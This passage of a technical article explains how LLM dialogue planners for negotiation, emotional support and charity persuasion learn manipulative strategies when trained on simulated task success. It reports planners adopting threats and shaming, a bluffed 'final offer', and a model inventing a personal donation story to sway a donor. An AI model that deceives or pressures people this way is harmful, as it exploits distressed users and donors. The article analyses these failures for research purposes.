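# How training on task success leads LLM dialogue planners to manipulative strategies in negotiation, emotional support and persuasion

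## Dialogue planners, their three test tasks and what counts as manipulation

A dialogue planner chooses the next conversational move for a large language model, such as "make a counter-offer" or "reflect the other person's feelings", and the model writes the words. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners in price negotiation, emotional support and charity persuasion, and found that they relied heavily on a few moves. When the researchers added threats, minimisation, shaming and similar moves to the options, the two planners they tracked through training chose them more and more often, and success rates often rose at the same time.

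In these conversations, language models played the seller, the person in distress and the potential donor, and another language model decided whether the planner had succeeded. The finding therefore concerns what planners learn to do to language models, and it is harder to establish how far it applies to humans.

Dialogue planners exist because chat models are poor at taking the initiative. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trace this weakness to training. A model that has learned to follow instructions tends to accommodate whoever is talking to it, which is a disadvantage when it plays a buyer seeking a discount. Adding a small planner that only picks the strategy is much cheaper than retraining a whole language model for each task.

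The split between strategy and wording predates ChatGPT. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed it for bargaining programs in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, because earlier systems that learned both at once with the outcome as their reward had started producing ungrammatical or repetitive sentences. One module chooses an act such as propose(price=50), and another turns it into a sentence offering a brand-new bike for just $50.

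### One turn of a negotiation

In one of the test cases that Deng and colleagues publish, the system plays a buyer who hopes to pay $135 for a used mattress listed at $150. The seller has just named the list price.

The planner, a language model much smaller than ChatGPT, reads the conversation so far and picks one strategy from a fixed list, in this case "use comparatives". Each strategy has a prewritten instruction, here to propose a vague price by comparison with the existing one. The speaking model (ChatGPT in this experiment) receives that instruction along with its role, the item description and the target price. It then writes the buyer's line, in which the buyer says they can't afford that much and asks whether the seller could lower the price.

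The simulated user, a second language model prompted to play the seller, then replies that $145 is the lowest it can go. It works from the conversation and its own brief, with no strategy instruction. Next, the critic, a third language model, reads the transcript and answers a fixed question about whether the two have reached a deal and at what price. Deng and colleagues average ten of its answers to reduce the effect of randomness in any one. There is no deal yet, so the planner chooses a strategy again. During training, it also receives a small penalty for the delay.

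In the mattress case, the planner then chose "disagree with a proposal" three times in a row. The speaking model worded the first refusal as a firm budget of $135, the second as a "final offer" and the third as the most it could pay. The buyer then accepted the seller's offer of $137.50, so the "final offer" was a bluff. The bluff came from the speaking model, because the planner had chosen only to disagree. A planner can choose a threat only if somebody has put threats on its list, but the speaking model can still word a harmless choice from that list in a harmful way.

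Deng and colleagues checked the critic and the simulated users on 50 machine-played dialogues per task. The critic's judgments agreed closely with human labels, with an F1 score (a joint measure of misses and false alarms, where 100 is perfect) above 93 in both negotiation and emotional support. Two annotators rated the simulated users at least as natural and as true to their role as the people in the original conversations. Neither check tests what matters for manipulation, which is whether a simulated seller gives in to pressure that would make a real seller walk away.

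### The three tasks

Each task comes with a dataset of conversations between humans. In Deng and colleagues' set-up, the planner first learns to imitate the human choices in these conversations, which also supply the scenarios. Training then continues with conversations between machines.

| | Price negotiation | Emotional support | Charity persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CraigslistBargain | ESConv | PersuasionForGood |
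| Human dialogues | 6,682 | 1,300 | 1,017 |
| Speaking model plays | buyer | supporter | persuader |
| Simulated user plays | seller | help-seeker | potential donor |
| Critic judges | whether there is a deal, and at what price | whether the help-seeker's problem has eased | whether the person would donate |
| Ordinary strategies | 11 | 8 | 10 |

For CraigslistBargain, He and colleagues took real advertisements from the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist, a classified-ads site, and paid online workers to haggle over them. Both sides see the listing price, and the buyer also has a private target of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times that price. Later planners choose from 11 plain strategies, such as asking a question about the product, proposing a first price, proposing a counter price, agreeing and disagreeing. The human bargaining went beyond these moves. The researchers encouraged workers to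 embellish the goods and to negotiate extras such as free delivery, and some workers went further unprompted, including a buyer who gave a very sick mother as the reason for a low offer.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues introduced ESConv in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021), adapting its framework from Helping Skills Theory, a model of how counsellors work. In each conversation, a help-seeker describes a problem, such as fear of losing a job, and a supporter tries to ease it. *FiSMiness* (2025), a paper on a later support system, gives the framework's three stages as exploration, comforting and action. Every supporter utterance in the data is labelled with one of eight strategies, including self-disclosure, reflection of feelings, providing suggestions, and affirmation and reassurance. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional support dialogue systems, finds ESConv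 insufficient for real-world situations and for the full range of counselling strategies.

For PersuasionForGood, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019, *Persuasion for Good*) paired online workers at random and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their task payment to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders received tips and example sentences, while their partners knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Afterwards both people privately entered a donation amount, and 54% of the persuaders' partners gave something. Wang and colleagues sorted the persuaders' strategies into seven appeals and three kinds of inquiry. The appeals include logical appeals, which argue from evidence, and credibility appeals, which cite the charity's record or link to its website. In self-modelling, the persuader promises to donate first. In foot-in-the-door, the persuader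 starts with a tiny request and follows it with a larger one.

The simulated version of this last task is much simpler, since no real money is involved. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned the ten strategies into instructions for a planner. After every turn, they asked the simulated donor whether it would be interested in donating, and counted a yes as success. Huang and colleagues instead have a separate critic judge whether the persuasion succeeded.

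The tasks differ in how far the two sides want the same thing. *Let's Negotiate!* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of negotiation systems, classes both CraigslistBargain and PersuasionForGood as distributive, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. A tactic that would pass as tough bargaining with a seller, who expects the buyer to push for a lower price, can't be excused that way in emotional support, because a person in distress does not expect the supporter to be an opponent.

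### How the conversations are scored

The success rate is the share of conversations that reach the goal before a turn limit, which was eight turns for Deng and colleagues and ten for Zhang and colleagues. The criterion for reaching the goal depends on the task. In emotional support, Deng and colleagues use the critic to classify whether the help-seeker feels worse, the same or better, or has had the problem solved. They convert these four answers into numbers from −1 to 1, average ten samples, and count the goal as reached if the average is above 0.5.

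The average number of turns measures speed, and lower is better. In one ESConv case, a patient fears for their job after reading an email about cost-cutting. With the trained planner, the conversation ends in success after three turns, when the patient feels ready to start looking for ways to cope. ChatGPT without a planner needed seven turns. Deng and colleagues present the shorter conversation as more efficient, which it is by this measure, but a frightened person might have wanted to talk for longer.

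A deal by itself says little about how well a buyer bargained, since anyone can close by paying the asking price. Negotiation therefore has a third score:

sale-to-list ratio = (deal price − seller's target) / (buyer's target − seller's target)

The seller's target is the listing price. Suppose it is $600 and the buyer hopes to pay $400. A deal at $420 scores (420 − 600) / (400 − 600) = −180 / −200 = 0.9, and a deal at $500 scores 0.5. The score is 1 if the buyer pays exactly the hoped-for price, and 0 if the buyer pays the full listing price or the talks end without a deal.

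The ratio depends only on prices. In a sample human dialogue from He and colleagues, a seller lists a television at $275, sells it for $225 to a buyer whose target was $192, and agrees to deliver it. The ratio is 0.60 with or without the delivery, and whether or not the seller would deal with this buyer again.

The ratio can also rise while the success rate falls. Deng and colleagues first trained their planner to imitate human bargainers, then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good outcomes. The second step raised the average ratio from 0.23 to 0.34, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 66% to 61%. Since failed talks count as zeros in the average, the ratio among completed deals must have risen from about 0.34 to about 0.55. The planner had learned to hold out for better terms and lost some deals as a result. Deng and colleagues expected this, because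 a buyer who maximises its own gain makes the seller less willing to deal.

He et al. trained one version of their bargaining agent for its own profit and another for fairness, which they measured by the gap between the two sides' gains. Deng et al. and Zhang et al. kept the self-interested kind of reward for their planners. None of the three scores measures how the planner achieved the deal, the relief or the donation, so a planner that gets a price by argument can score the same as one that gets it by intimidation.

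### Manipulation, persuasion and hard bargaining

AI research has no settled definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) arranges existing notions along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change someone's behaviour, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence is harmful. A planner clearly has such an incentive, since its reward depends on what the other side says.

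Intent is harder to establish. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, relay a test that does not depend on inner experience, under which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A planner that searches through possible continuations before each move fits this test well. One that learned its preferences in training and only outputs a label fits less well, although the training did similar work in advance. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers' aims or from effects they could have foreseen, much as the law does with negligence. That seems to fit planners better, because people chose the reward and wrote the list of labels.

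The hardest question in defining manipulation is whether it must be covert. The most influential view in the field defines it as hidden influence, but Franklin and colleagues object that guilt trips are a standard counterexample. The target of a guilt trip may see exactly what is going on and still give in. Threats are no more hidden than guilt trips. A definition broad enough to cover both is influence that works through pressure, deceit or exploited weakness instead of reasons the other person could accept. This definition includes open threats, which a stricter vocabulary would call coercion.

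Honest persuasion gives reasons that hold up when checked, such as a charity's published accounts. Hard bargaining can be unpleasant and still be honest. For example, a buyer who truthfully refuses to pay more than $420 gives the seller useful information.

That makes the final offer a disputable case. Huang and colleagues print a sofa negotiation in which the buyer says "$420 cash, final price", which they label an aggressive demand, and later "$420 right now or no deal", which they label threat-making. But every buyer has the right to walk away, and saying so doesn't threaten anything the seller was owed. Whether a final offer is manipulative depends largely on whether it is really final. The sofa buyer held at $420 and got it, so we can't tell from the transcript whether the buyer would have paid more. The mattress buyer's final offer was false, but professional negotiators also disagree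 about whether that is deceit or a bluff that any seller would discount.

Whether blunt advice counts as manipulation is disputable for a different reason. Huang and colleagues count directing the help-seeker as inappropriate in emotional support. But ESConv lists providing suggestions as an ordinary support strategy, and *ESCoT* (2024), which extends that list with the help of experienced counsellors, adds "take responsibility" and "homework assignment" from the same helping-skills tradition. Telling an anxious person what to do may be poor counselling, especially too early, but it is done openly and the person can ignore it. A planner that becomes more directive therefore gives worse support by the study's standard, but it hasn't necessarily become manipulative.

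In the charity task, by contrast, some of the ordinary strategies are already suspect. Wang and colleagues include eliciting anger and guilt under emotion appeal, and foot-in-the-door works by getting agreement to a small request so that a larger one is harder to refuse. Zhang and colleagues give their planner these strategies as legitimate options, with an instruction to elicit specific emotions to influence the other person. A planner can therefore learn to use guilt to persuade a donor from the standard list, even before researchers add shaming to it.

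## How planners turn simulated conversations into a learned strategy

The scores a planner receives during training determine whether it comes to favour guilt or any other strategy on its list. Much of the later work builds on PPDPP (plug-and-play dialogue policy planner), which Deng and colleagues published in 2023. Its successors choose strategies in different ways but keep most of its scoring.

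### From human examples to self-play

Deng and colleagues describe a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for a series of decisions. The state s_t at turn t is the whole dialogue so far. The planner picks an action a_t, one strategy from the list. The speaking model and the simulated user then each add a line, which produces the next state, and the planner receives a reward r_t. The goal of training is to find the policy (a rule that gives each strategy a probability in each state) with the largest expected total reward per conversation.

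The policy in PPDPP is a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, that takes the dialogue as input and outputs a probability for each strategy. In the imitation stage, Deng and colleagues train it on human dialogues cut off at some turn, raising the probability it assigns to the strategy the human used next.

In the second stage, two instances of ChatGPT play out the scenarios under the planner's direction, in 1,000 conversations of at most eight turns. Both run at temperature zero, which makes a model give the same reply to the same input, so differences between two runs of the same scenario come mainly from the planner's choices.

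The critic runs at a high temperature, so the ten answers that Deng and colleagues average after each turn can differ. Its possible verdicts count as follows:

| Task | Verdicts and their numbers | Average needed for success |
|---|---|---|
| Price negotiation | no deal −1; deal 1 | 1 |
| Emotional support | feels worse −1; feels the same −0.5; feels better 0.5; problem solved 1 | above 0.5 |
| Tutoring (English to Italian) | wrong translation −1; no attempt −0.5; partly right 0.5; fully right 1 | 1 |

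Tutoring was the third task in Deng and colleagues' experiments, which did not include charity persuasion.

In negotiation, the average can reach 1 only if all ten answers report a deal. The critic then extracts the price, and the reward becomes the sale-to-list ratio. The threshold for success is much lower in emotional support, where nine answers of "feels better" and one of "problem solved" average 0.55, so the conversation ends as a success. But the question is whether the problem has been solved, and the full "feels better" answer begins with "No".

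Every turn that leaves the conversation unfinished earns a reward of −0.1. If the eighth turn ends without success, the last reward is the critic's average at that point. In a negotiation, that average is −1 when all ten answers are "no deal".

Once the conversation is over, the planner's weights θ change a little for each strategy it chose:

θ ← θ + α · R_t · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the planner gave the chosen strategy, and ∇ log π_θ is the direction of change that would raise this probability fastest. The step size α is small, and the return R_t is the sum of the rewards from turn t to the end. A positive return makes the strategy more likely in similar conversations, and a negative one makes it less likely. Deng and colleagues print a minus sign before α, but the standard rule has a plus. They also apply a discount factor of 0.999, which changes a reward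 by less than 1% over eight turns.

This rule credits every strategy in a successful conversation, whether or not it helped. If a buyer says hello, asks about the colour and then makes an offer that the seller accepts, all three moves can become more likely. These errors cancel out only over many conversations.

### What the reward pays for

Suppose that the reward for success is 1 and each unfinished turn subtracts 0.1, and ignore the discount. If the conversation succeeds on turn 3, after two unfinished turns, the opening move gets a return of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it succeeds on turn 7, after six unfinished turns, the return is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The update therefore reinforces the opening of the short conversation twice as strongly as the opening of the long one. Moves that bring success quickly also have the advantage of reducing the risk of reaching the turn limit.

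In a negotiation, we can express the penalty in money. In the earlier example, an item is listed at $600 and the buyer hopes to pay $400. A deal at $500 on turn 3 returns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and a deal at $420 on turn 7 returns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The four extra turns have to lower the price by $80, or $20 a turn, to break even.

Deng and colleagues added the −0.1 penalty to promote efficiency, and few buyers would object to a shorter negotiation. In emotional support, the same penalty applies to a turn spent listening, unless the critic already rates the problem as solved.

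Like the test scores, the reward doesn't depend on how the planner got its result. The bluffing mattress buyer closed at $137.50, which gives a ratio of (137.50 − 150) / (135 − 150) = 0.83. An honest buyer who closed at the same price would have earned the same ratio. The user only has to say yes, so a donor who agrees in order to end an unpleasant conversation counts as much as one who finds the charity convincing. Later regret can't affect the reward, because the simulated conversation ends when the user agrees.

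Training on task success can penalize bad conduct only if the simulated user notices and resents it before the conversation ends. An insulted seller may walk away, and the planner then loses the deal, but an undetected lie does not reduce the planner's reward.

### What reinforcement learning changed

To see what each stage contributes, Deng and colleagues trained planners with one of the two stages left out.

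| Training | Negotiations ending in a deal | Sale-to-list ratio | Emotional-support success | Average turns in emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.5% | 0.228 | 73.1% | 5.24 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 62.2% | 0.335 | 83.8% | 4.68 |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.338 | 84.6% | 4.56 |

In negotiation, reinforcement learning led to better prices but fewer deals, as described earlier. In emotional support, it led to more successes in fewer turns. The test sets are small, so the drop of ten deals across 188 negotiations could easily be due to chance. The gain of 15 successes across 130 emotional support conversations is less likely to be.

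Imitating human dialogues made little difference to the final scores. In emotional support, a planner trained without them succeeded in one fewer conversation than the full version. Similar scores don't prove that the two planners use the same strategies, but they give little reason to think that early imitation restrains a planner later. Nothing in the update rule keeps the planner close to the human choices it first learned.

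The planner also bargained better when the reward was more finely graded. When the reward was a single verdict per turn instead of the average of ten, the sale-to-list ratio reached only 0.262. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the average having many possible values, which makes it easier for the planner to distinguish slightly better outcomes from slightly worse ones.

### Adding a guess about the other person's mind

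PPDPP's only input is the transcript, which Zhang and colleagues argue leads it to treat everyone alike. Before each choice, their planner, TRIP, uses a language model to write notes on what the other person seems to want, such as the price a seller is aiming for or whether a potential donor intends to give, and what the person is likely to bring up next. The planner itself, a small classifier much like the one in PPDPP, receives these notes along with the dialogue.

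TRIP also trains against 40 simulated users instead of one. Each has its own personality and a set of tactics for resisting persuasion, and the planner's success varies with the user's personality.

The reward is similar to PPDPP's. A donation scores 1, a deal scores its sale-to-list ratio, failure scores −1, and each turn that doesn't end the conversation subtracts 0.1. With a limit of ten turns, the opening move has a return of 0.8 if the donor agrees on turn 3 and −1.9 if the donor never agrees (nine penalties and the final −1). Most of that gap comes from the donor's agreement, and the planner gets the same reward for it whatever means it used.

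| Planner | Negotiations ending in a deal | Sale-to-list ratio | Donation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP | 68.9% | 0.410 | 55.3% |
| TRIP without the guesses about the user | 69.9% | 0.388 | 51.3% |
| TRIP trained on one simulated user | 57.7% | 0.351 | 44.0% |
| PPDPP | 58.6% | 0.314 | 32.3% |

Most of TRIP's advantage comes from training with a variety of simulated users. Its guesses about the user helped with donations and prices, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the seller's reluctance to deal with a buyer who is out for the largest gain, which is much like Deng and colleagues' explanation for their own lost deals.

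In one of Zhang and colleagues' sample conversations, a simulated donor objects that they have children to support. PPDPP reassures the donor about the charity's finances. TRIP chooses "personal story", and the speaking model writes that it is a parent too and has given $100. The model has no children and no money, and it made up both claims to match the donor's objection. Zhang and colleagues present the reply as a sign of deeper understanding, and it does respond to what the donor said. "Personal story" is one of the planner's ordinary strategies, and a donation won this way still earns a reward of 1.

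### Searching through possible conversations

A planner can also look ahead without any training. GDP-Zero, which Xiao Yu and two colleagues introduced in 2023 for charity persuasion, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. He, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Planning Like Human*, describe how it works in dialogue. Before each real turn, the system plays out imaginary continuations, and each of these simulations has four steps:

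1. Selection follows the most promising strategies tried so far, to the edge of what the search has explored.
2. Expansion adds new strategies at that point.
3. Evaluation scores the conversation that has resulted.
4. Backpropagation passes the score back to all the strategies that led there.

After a set number of simulations, the system uses the strategy that the search chose most often. In GDP-Zero, a prompted language model also supplies the initial guess about which strategies are worth trying.

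GDP-Zero has no learned weights, so it can't drift towards threats during training, as the planners tracked by Huang and colleagues did. But it still searches for whatever works on a simulated person, and it starts afresh at every turn. According to He, Liao and colleagues, a decision with ten simulations can take 30 calls to a language model, compared with three for a trained planner. GDP-Zero also did worse than PPDPP in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, with deals in 44.4% of negotiations and donations in 24.7% of persuasion attempts.

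He, Liao and colleagues combine the two approaches in DPDP (dual-process dialogue planning), named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A trained planner chooses the next strategy unless its two most probable strategies have similar probabilities, in which case the system uses tree search. If the threshold for that gap is 0.2, for example, a planner that gives "question" 0.70 and "reflection of feelings" 0.10 acts at once, but one that gives them 0.40 and 0.35 starts a search.

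DPDP also uses the critic in the imitation stage, where it scores every turn of the human dialogues. The planner copies each human choice more or less strongly depending on these scores, so task success affects what it learns from people even before self-play begins. During self-play, tree search picks the moves, and the planner learns from the results.

For emotional support, He, Liao and colleagues lowered the score for a "feels better" verdict from 0.5 to 0.1. If the bar for success stays at 0.5, at least five of the ten answers must be "problem solved", where PPDPP needed one. The conversations nevertheless became shorter. PPDPP averaged 4.56 turns, while DPDP averaged 3.61 with its trained planner alone and 2.13 with tree search, which had a success rate of 99.2%.

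He, Liao and colleagues do not believe these numbers. They write that the critic misjudged the help-seeker's state and ended conversations too early, since two turns are unlikely to resolve anybody's problem, and that PPDPP has similar trouble. The critic marked the problem as solved sooner when the search for a good verdict was more thorough. The researchers add that the same bias affects the rewards during training, which matters more than an inflated test score because the planner learns from the critic's mistakes.

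In negotiation, more search had a different effect:

| Share of decisions made by search | Negotiations ending in a deal | Sale-to-list ratio | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.5% | 0.411 | 5.03 |
| 22% | 83.0% | 0.310 | 3.69 |
| 51% | 94.7% | 0.312 | 2.77 |
| 60% | 96.8% | 0.286 | 2.49 |
| all | 97.3% | 0.273 | 2.78 |

When search made every decision, nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but the buyer paid more. Among completed deals, the ratio fell from about 0.55 to 0.28. He, Liao and colleagues suspect that the search accepts any result above a preset threshold, while the trained planner learns to seek better ones. Optimising for success therefore doesn't always produce a harder bargainer, because when any deal counts as success, giving in is often the easiest way to get one. The incentive to press the seller comes from rewarding the planner for a better price. In emotional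 support and charity persuasion, the planner has nothing comparable to concede.

### What the planners of 2026 reward

Tree search is too slow for many live conversations, so *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, AAAI 2026) replaces it with a shortlist. A language model with fixed weights proposes four strategies, then a small network estimates the total future reward of each and usually picks the highest. The network is trained by Q-learning, which compares its estimate with the reward it receives plus its estimate for the next turn. Each turn takes four calls to a language model.

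DialogXpert also labels the user's emotion after every turn. The labels help the language model choose its shortlist, and they go to the critic, whose reward reflects emotional alignment as well as progress on the task. Unlike PPDPP's reward, it therefore depends partly on how the conversation feels to the other person. Rakib and colleagues present this as a way to avoid tone-deaf replies.

But feelings are a poor measure of fair treatment. In negotiation, the version that tracked emotions closed more deals and paid the simulated seller less than the version that did not. Its average sale-to-list ratio was 0.439, against 0.316, where a higher ratio means a better price for the buyer. A seller in a good mood may be easier to persuade to accept a lower price. The reward can discourage open hostility, but a comforting lie could still score well on both emotion and task success.

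The conversations are also still very short. With its strongest language model, DialogXpert averages 2.31 turns in emotional support and reports success in 98.8% of cases. He, Liao and colleagues had called conversations this short unrealistic when they saw them in their own results. As in their work, a language model decides when the help-seeker's problem is solved.

Ma, Chen and colleagues change the scoring more in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (September 2026). Their method, CSTPO, gives a reward only when the conversation ends and does not penalize extra turns, up to a limit of 30. In emotional support, a language model rates the improvement in the person's emotions and the feasibility of their plan of action, each from 0 to 4, and the reward is the sum divided by 8. In negotiation, the reward is still the sale-to-list ratio, now limited to the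 range from 0 to 1. For donations, the reward is 1 only if the commitment is voluntary and still stands when the conversation ends.

The last condition makes the reward depend on consent, which neither PPDPP nor TRIP does. It made almost no difference to the scores. Before reinforcement learning, 43% of test conversations produced a commitment and 42% produced one that met the condition. Afterwards, both figures were 46%. This could mean either that nearly all the commitments were freely given or that the judge, which sees the transcript but not the simulated user's inner state, seldom recognises pressure. The condition also doesn't rule out cases where a donor agrees willingly because of an invented story.

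Training raised the average reward on all three tasks, from 0.582 to 0.624 in emotional support, from 0.420 to 0.460 in charity persuasion and from 0.440 to 0.491 in negotiation. Almost all of the gain in emotional support came from the rating of the person's plan (2.36 to 2.68), while the rating for emotional improvement barely changed (2.29 to 2.31). Getting a distressed person to agree to a workable plan is a more demanding goal than getting them to say they feel better, but it may favour a supporter who gives directions.

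CSTPO also replaces the separate trained planner and untrained speaking model with one language model, Qwen3-14B, which it trains to write a strategy label and then the sentence. To separate the effect of the strategy from that of the wording, the training procedure returns to a saved point in the conversation, tries two strategies with two wordings each, and continues all four versions to the end. Suppose the expected reward at that point is 0.4, and two wordings of a counter-offer lead to rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. The strategy gets credit for their average of 0.6, which is 0.2 above the expected reward. If the expected reward for a counter-offer at that point is also 0.6, the better wording gets credit for a further 0.1.

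Ma and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive planners could exert undue influence on real users, and do not claim theirs is ready for use. He, Liao and colleagues warned that scammers could use DPDP. Both warnings concern deployment, but training can cause problems before then. In PPDPP, the mattress buyer's false "final offer" was an accident of wording, and the update adjusted only the planner's choice to disagree. Under CSTPO, if the bluff gets a better price than an honest refusal, training makes the bluff itself more likely. Ma and colleagues also omit the penalty that developers often use to keep a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning.

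## Why optimisation narrows the range of strategies

The penalty that Ma and colleagues left out limits how far training can move a planner from its initial behaviour. If it is weak or missing, a slight advantage in simulation can turn a rare strategy into the usual one. For the same reason, a planner's measured success can rise while its success with people falls.

### From a small error to a large change

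With the penalty, training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and π is the policy after training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. It is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the strategies a that the trained planner chooses. A large β makes it expensive to depart from the starting policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines, by setting the derivative for each option to zero:

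π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

The formula multiplies each strategy's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its expected reward r(a). The sign ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call the resulting distribution the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had the same result by 2007, and researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

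In an invented example, a planner has four strategies and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Three are ordinary strategies that each succeed 50% of the time, both with simulated users and with people. The fourth, threats, succeeds 60% of the time in simulation but only 30% with people, who are more likely to walk away. At the start, threats make up 4% of the planner's choices and each ordinary strategy makes up 32%.

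The odds of a threat are therefore 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. In simulation, a threat earns 0.1 more than anything else, so training multiplies these odds by exp(0.1/β). At β = 0.05 the factor is e² ≈ 7.4, and at β = 0.02 it is e⁵ ≈ 148.

| β | Share of threats | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 4% | 50.4% | 49.2% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
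| 0.05 | 24% | 52.4% | 45.3% |
| 0.02 | 86% | 58.6% | 32.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 60.0% | 30.0% |

A developer who sees only the simulated results would conclude that training is going well and that a weaker penalty improves it. The fault is in the reward, since training at β = 0.05 would have cut threats to less than 0.1% of choices if the simulated users had responded to threats as people do.

How far training shifts the planner's choices depends on the difference in reward divided by β, so the scale of the rewards matters as much as the penalty. Under TRIP's rewards, the opening move's return is 2.7 higher if the dialogue reaches agreement on turn 3 than if it never does, so a ten-point difference in the success rate changes the expected return by 0.27 instead of 0.1. With β still at 0.05, threats would make up 90% of choices instead of 24%.

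The example treats every conversation as the same, but real planners take the context into account. The formula then applies separately at each point in a conversation, with r(a) as the expected total reward after choosing a. For example, a planner could learn to threaten only hesitant sellers and stay polite with the rest.

### Training without a penalty

PPDPP's update has no penalty, which amounts to β = 0. The best policy is then to choose the highest-scoring strategy every time, however small its lead. In practice, training stops before the planner reaches this policy.

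Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the concentration proceeds. They consider a learner that repeatedly picks one option and collects a reward, with no sampling noise and no difficulty in exploring. The relative probability of two options i and j changes as follows:

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j

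The advantage A_i is the option's reward minus the average reward of the current policy. Because the advantage is multiplied by the option's probability, popular options gain faster than rare ones. In the invented example, threats start at a probability of 4% with an advantage of 0.6 − 0.504 = 0.096, and they gain on each ordinary strategy at a rate of about 0.005. Once they make up half of all choices, their advantage has shrunk to 0.05, but the rate has risen more than sixfold to 0.033. A developer might therefore see little change for a long time and then a rapid shift.

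The same feedback can favour one of several equally good options. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, to train a learner on a grid with four equally rewarding regions. The learner put most of its probability on one region. They argue that this result doesn't depend on unequal rewards, but by their own equation this is true only if some other option does worse. When all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. This exception hardly matters for dialogue planners, because some strategy almost always does worse than the rest.

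A penalty prevents total collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting policy gives every option some probability, the best penalised policy does too. But that policy may still have very little variety. In the invented example, each ordinary strategy has a probability of only 4.6% at β = 0.02.

With yes-or-no rewards, such as a critic's verdict that the donor has agreed, a weak penalty may preserve even less variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that cannot represent the best penalised policy exactly. When the penalty weight β is small, even a slight gain in the success rate outweighs any drift from the starting policy. Training then tends towards a few outputs that almost always succeed, instead of the full range of successful ones. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction and doesn't specify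 how small β has to be for a particular planner.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimised rewards

The gap between the two success rates in the example is a case of Goodhart's law, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as "when a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure". Success with simulated users was a fair guide to success with people while threats were rare, but it became a bad one because training selected for threats, the strategy for which the two rates differed.

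Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against these imperfect copies. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and later fell. In these experiments, a KL penalty could keep the model from moving too far. At a given distance from the start, it also raised the model's score on the copy, but it brought no measurable improvement in the gold score.

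The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preference data. It uses GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The same kind of curve fits these methods well. Some of the over-optimisation came from simple features such as response length, but correcting for length did not remove it and may have made it worse.

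How far it is safe to optimise depends on how much feedback went into the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The logarithm means that extra data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

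Dialogue planners may not get even this slow improvement. Aouad and colleagues study errors that come from having too little feedback of the right kind. If a simulated seller gives in to threats more often than people do, correcting the error requires information about people, because more conversations with that seller will only give a more precise estimate of how often it gives in.

The invented planner's success with people falls from the start because it has nothing useful to learn. Real planners usually do, so their results with people could improve early in training and worsen later, as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law to explain why planners adopted inappropriate strategies as their success rates rose. But they measured success only in simulation, and they infer from the strategies themselves that real conversations would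 suffer. That is plausible for threats and shaming, but they have no equivalent of the gold score to show when the decline begins or how steep it is.

### Measuring a planner's favourites

Huang and colleagues took their main measure, preference bias (B), from *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Kang and colleagues gave language models parts of ESConv conversations and asked which of the eight support strategies should come next. They treated the human supporter's choice as the correct answer, then counted how often a model chose strategy i when the answer was j.

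A Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players, turns these counts into a preference p for each strategy. It treats each wrong answer as a match that the chosen strategy won against the correct one. The probability that i beats j is p_i/(p_i + p_j). Kang and colleagues start with all preferences equal, update them 20 times to fit the counts, and rescale them so that their average is 1. B is the standard deviation:

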